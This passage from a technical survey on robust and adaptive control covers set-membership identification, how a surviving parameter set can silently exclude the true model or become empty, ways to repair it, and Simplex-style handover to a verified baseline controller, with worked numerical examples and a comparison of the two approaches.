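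A controller may not need a person or a risky experiment when the missing fact is easy to look up. Before acting, the language agent in *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) scores each of its assumptions by importance to the task, relevance to the next action, age and reported uncertainty. If the score justifies a check, the agent reads the current value from the environment, corrects the assumption and plans again. This works better for stored records than for worn brakes, whose condition may only show in use. Because the score depends partly on the agent's own confidence, the agent may skip a check when it is confidently wrong.

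## When the surviving set is wrong, empty or too large to use

Every guarantee over a surviving set depends on a calculation showing that an action is acceptable under every model in the set, and on the assumption that the real system is one of those models. If both hold, the guarantee covers the real system even if the data never identify it, as the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) points out. A computer can check the calculation, but a single disturbance can make the assumption false, and the controller may not detect the change.

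### A failure without an alarm

In the running example, x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), suppose a is 2 and the controller assumes disturbances between −1 and 1. It uses the tube rule described earlier to hold the state as high as possible below the limit of 6. The first disturbance is −1.2, and all later ones stay within the bound.

| State | Input | Disturbance | Next state | Values of a this allows | Surviving set |
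|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −1.2 | 4.8 | 1.45 to 1.95 | 1.45 to 1.95 |
| 4.8 | −4.66 | 0.66 | 5.6 | 1.93 to 2.35 | 1.93 to 1.95 |
| 5.6 | −5.92 | 0.8 | 6.08 | 1.96 to 2.32 | empty |

The first transition removes the true value of *a* from the set. The remaining interval is 0.5 wide, the same width a permitted disturbance would have left, so it doesn't look wrong. The second transition is valid, but it narrows this wrong interval to 0.02. The controller then treats *a* as almost exactly known and raises its target from 3.5 to 4.94. An ordinary disturbance pushes the state past the limit, and the same measurement shows the violation and empties the set.

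### What an empty set proves

If the arithmetic is right, an empty set proves that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one. The equation may have the wrong form, the value of *a* may have changed, a disturbance may have exceeded the bound, or a sensor may be faulty. An empty set is a useful second alarm after the one that falsified the original model, and checking for it takes almost no extra computation because the controller computes the set anyway. Empty sets are also common in practice. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) describes earlier work on real robot arms in which the sets often came out empty. The engineers had to raise the assumed bounds by hand, and they left out outliers.

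A non-empty set proves much less, because its models have only fitted the data so far. After the first transition in the table, the set becomes empty only if a later disturbance of magnitude above 1 − 0.05|x| pushes the state away from zero. If disturbances are uniform between −1 and 1, this has a 12 per cent chance of happening per step at x = 4.8 and a 2.5 per cent chance at x = 1. A controller that keeps the state close to zero can therefore use a wrong set for a long time. Enclosing the set in a simpler shape can delay detection further, because the shape may still contain models when the exact set is empty.

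When the limits are statistical, an empty set suggests that the model is wrong but does not prove it. *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018), an econometrics paper, notes that an estimated set can be empty by chance in a small sample even when the model is correct.

A guarantee can also fail when the set is right. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) first derives a controller that assumes exact state measurements during operation. The controller's stability guarantee does not cover large measurement disturbances, so the paper adds a second design that allows for them.

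### Repairing the set

The next table applies several repairs to the three transitions above.

| Repair | Values of a that remain | Contains the true value, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bound that fits the data, 1.03 | 1.958 only | no |
| Bound of 1.2 | 1.93 to 2 | yes |
| Bound of 1 + 0.1\|x\| | 1.86 to 2.05 | yes |
| Bound of 1, one violation allowed | 1.93 to 1.95 and 1.96 to 2.32 | yes |

The simplest repair is to raise the disturbance bound, but the smallest increase that makes the data consistent does not make the set correct. Econometricians call a value like 1.958 pseudo-true because it satisfies the relaxed conditions but need not describe the real system. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) adds a separate correction to each measurement's bounds, and the sizes of these corrections show which bounds to widen or which measurements to remove. It also requires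 the repaired set to contain a ball of a chosen radius, so the set cannot shrink to a single point.

Such corrections can widen the wrong measurement's bound. In the example, widening only the first transition's bound to 1.06 would restore consistency, and so would widening only the last one's to 1.08. A method that minimises the total correction widens the first, which is the right choice here, but only because the state was smaller there. *Consistency Analysis for Massively Inconsistent Datasets in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2017) shows how weighting the corrections can shift them to the right bound, although the designer then needs some prior idea of which measurements to doubt.

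Li and colleagues prove that when the assumed disturbance bound is too large, the surviving set stops shrinking at a size proportional to the excess. If disturbances never exceed 1 but the controller assumes 1.2, data from states up to 5 can leave a surviving interval 0.08 wide however long the controller runs. The controller must also stay an extra 0.2 away from every limit. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) starts with a deliberately oversized disturbance set and learns smaller ones online to make the plan less cautious.

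Liu and colleagues avoid an empty surviving set by choosing the model and its disturbance sets together. They require the predicted range of outputs to contain every recorded output, a property called reachset conformance, and look for the smallest such range. Fitting one value of a and one bound to the three transitions in a similar way gives a = 1.958 and a bound of 1.03. New data may still fall outside the fitted range.

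A richer model class is a better repair when the unexplained part depends on the state. The bound 1 + 0.1|x| covers the original disturbance and a parameter that varies by up to 0.1 in either direction. With this bound, however, data may never narrow the range of a to a width below 0.2, even at very large states. A wider class can also make control harder, because the best guaranteed peak in Ho's problem grows with the range of a. Some extensions may rule out stabilisation. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) investigates this for systems whose growth rate depends on an exponent, when the controller knows neither the exponent nor the coefficient in front of it.

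If violations of the bound are rare, the controller can keep every model that conflicts with at most q measurements. *Contractor Filters* (2026) uses this rule, called a relaxed intersection, for cases such as three distance readings, any one of which may be wrong. In the running example, allowing one violation returns the true value to the set, but the set splits into two pieces. A planner that needs a convex set would have to use the whole interval from 1.93 to 2.32, which is about twenty times as wide as the wrong interval. If violations keep occurring, their number will eventually exceed any fixed q. The measurement that the controller tolerates as an outlier may also be the first sign of a new fault.

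Statistical exclusion suits disturbances that have no hard limit. Suppose disturbances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each has a 4.6 per cent chance of exceeding a bound of 1 in magnitude, and any disturbance that does so while the state is not zero permanently removes the true model. The chance of this happening within 50 steps is about 90 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent would require a bound of 1.64, and a longer run would require a higher bound.

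When disturbances are unbounded, Li and colleagues recommend using confidence regions from least squares. There is always some chance that the true model lies outside these regions, and they can shrink more slowly than set-membership estimates. In a simulated tracking task with bounded disturbances, a tube controller that used set membership soon performed as well as one that was given the true model. The same controller took longer to reach that performance with least-squares regions.

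### A correct set that leaves no safe action

A set can contain the true system and still be too wide to use. With a state limit of 6 and disturbances of up to 1, a rule u = −kx can keep the state within the limit only if every surviving value of a is within 5/6 of k. *Stabilizing predictive control with persistence of excitation for constrained linear systems* states that, for given constraints, its tube controller can accept only a limited amount of parameter uncertainty.

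A safe input may exist even when a planner finds none. The planner may have used a fixed feedback gain that is too restrictive, or a simplified set that includes models already ruled out, like the box around the parallelogram in the earlier example. If the controller has time, it can try again with a more exact set.

If no input is safe under every survivor, the baseline's input isn't either. Handing over to the baseline then helps only if it has something the planner lacks, such as a mechanical brake or a shut-off valve. Otherwise the controller has to accept some risk, but it can try to gain time. For example, at x = 5 with a between 1.5 and 3, no controller can rule out a later violation, but the input −10 keeps the next state within 6. The resulting measurement narrows a to an interval at most 0.4 wide, which may exclude the dangerous values.

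If the controller misses a deadline, a safe input may exist that it has not yet found. As long as the surviving set has not grown, the rest of the last verified plan is still valid, so the controller can apply that plan's next step, including the feedback, and continue the calculation. It should keep each verified plan in memory until it has verified a new one. If an alarm readmits models, the old plan may be invalid, and the controller needs a baseline that works under the wider set.

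### Handing over to the baseline

Engineers often implement the handover with a Simplex architecture, in which a decision module chooses at each step between an advanced controller and a baseline. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the baseline's recoverable set as the permitted states from which the baseline can keep the system in that set forever. The decision module must switch to the baseline before the system leaves this set. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that computes which states the system could reach if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the baseline then took over. If any of those states breaks a limit, the baseline takes over immediately.

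With a surviving set, this check has to cover every survivor. In the running example, the baseline u = −1.8x works for |x| ≤ 5.5 if a is between 1.2 and 2.4. Suppose the state is 4, the surviving values run from 1.5 to 2, and the planner proposes u = −3. A check that used only the midpoint, a = 1.75, would accept this input because the next state would be at most 5. But if a is 2, the next state could be 6, where the baseline's guarantee no longer holds. Only inputs of −3.5 or below pass the check for every survivor. The gatekeeper framework similarly plans a return to its backup path before each exploratory detour.

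The recoverable set depends on which models survive. If a = 2.7 becomes possible after an alarm, the same baseline has no recoverable set within the limits. The designer should therefore work out in advance which models each baseline can handle.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, divide the parameters and states into small parts and certify safe regions for each baseline before operation. They then assemble the region for the current conditions while the system runs. The decision module can also switch between baselines. In simulation and on a real path-following robot, the method protected the system from an unverified learned controller. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control period. If the unknown parameter is constant,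 a controller could use such stored regions by requiring the state to lie in the baseline's region for every part that the surviving set intersects.

Sometimes nobody can verify the baseline in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Jäger and colleagues warn that checking everything during operation risks missed deadlines on small onboard computers, which is the problem the baseline was supposed to solve.

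A sudden handover between controllers can itself do harm. Pacemakers, for example, are sensitive to small changes in control. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives this example and proposes using a weighted mixture of the two controllers' outputs. Jäger and colleagues object that mixtures are hard to certify because the two commands may cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, for instance, their average could lead straight into it.

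### Returning from the baseline

Switching back too early can make a system oscillate between two controllers, and the combination can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum dwell time under the baseline before the advanced controller may return. With the baseline u = −1.8x and a between 1.2 and 2.4, the state satisfies |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.6|x(t)| + 1. A state that starts at 5.5 is therefore certain to be within 3 of zero after four steps.

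The dwell time only ensures that the state has settled. If the handover followed a falsified model or an empty set, the controller also needs a repaired set and a new plan that is safe under every model in that set before it returns. The repaired set should also explain measurements that the controller did not use to build it. Data from the baseline period can be used for this test, but they are less informative because the states are small and the gain is constant. The controller may then have to return with a wide set, or try a safe probe first.

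### The two responses compared

| | Acting over the surviving set | Switching to a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Prior assumptions | The model class contains the real system and the disturbance bound holds | The baseline still works from the current state after the fault |
| Verification effort | Set updates, planner and solver | Baseline, monitor and switching rule |
| Computing time | Grows with the number of states and unknown parameters | Usually short during operation, but can be long at the design stage |
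| Lost performance | Can fall as data exclude models | Lasts until the main controller returns |
| Recovery | Can continue the task with the changed system | Keeps the system safe until somebody repairs it or finds a new model |

Ho comes closest to a direct comparison of performance. For a between −D and D, the best fixed gain is zero, and its guaranteed peaks are those given earlier for an a that can change at every step. At D = 0.9, the guaranteed peak is 10, compared with 1.9 for the controller that uses the surviving set. This comparison assumes that a is constant and the disturbance bound is correct, and it covers only baselines with a fixed linear gain.

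If a fixed gain stabilizes the system, a single disturbance that exceeds the assumed bound causes a larger deviation that dies away, but the same disturbance can make a controller that relies on the surviving set permanently rule out the true model.

Most tube controllers require a single gain, which could itself serve as a stable baseline. For these controllers, updating the set improves performance but is not needed for stability. The drone tests of the gatekeeper framework give some idea of the benefit, but they included no fault or handover.

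One repetition of the ellipsoidal tube method took about 0.05 seconds for a system with two states. That is roughly 1,800 times as long as the method of Jäger and colleagues took, on average, to make a decision for a robot model that also had two states. The times come from experiments with different hardware and tasks, and the shorter one leaves out the work done at the design stage.

Only qualitative judgements of verification effort are available. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that puts most of this effort into the baseline, monitor and decision logic, so that engineers can use an advanced controller they cannot fully verify. A planner that uses the surviving set could be that advanced controller, which would combine the two responses. The baseline and the switching check would then need assumptions that do not depend on the set,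 because a wrong set could otherwise cause errors in both the planner and the check.

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests both responses on the same fault and compares their constraint violations, computing time and recovery time. There also seems to be no direct comparison of the work needed to verify each response.
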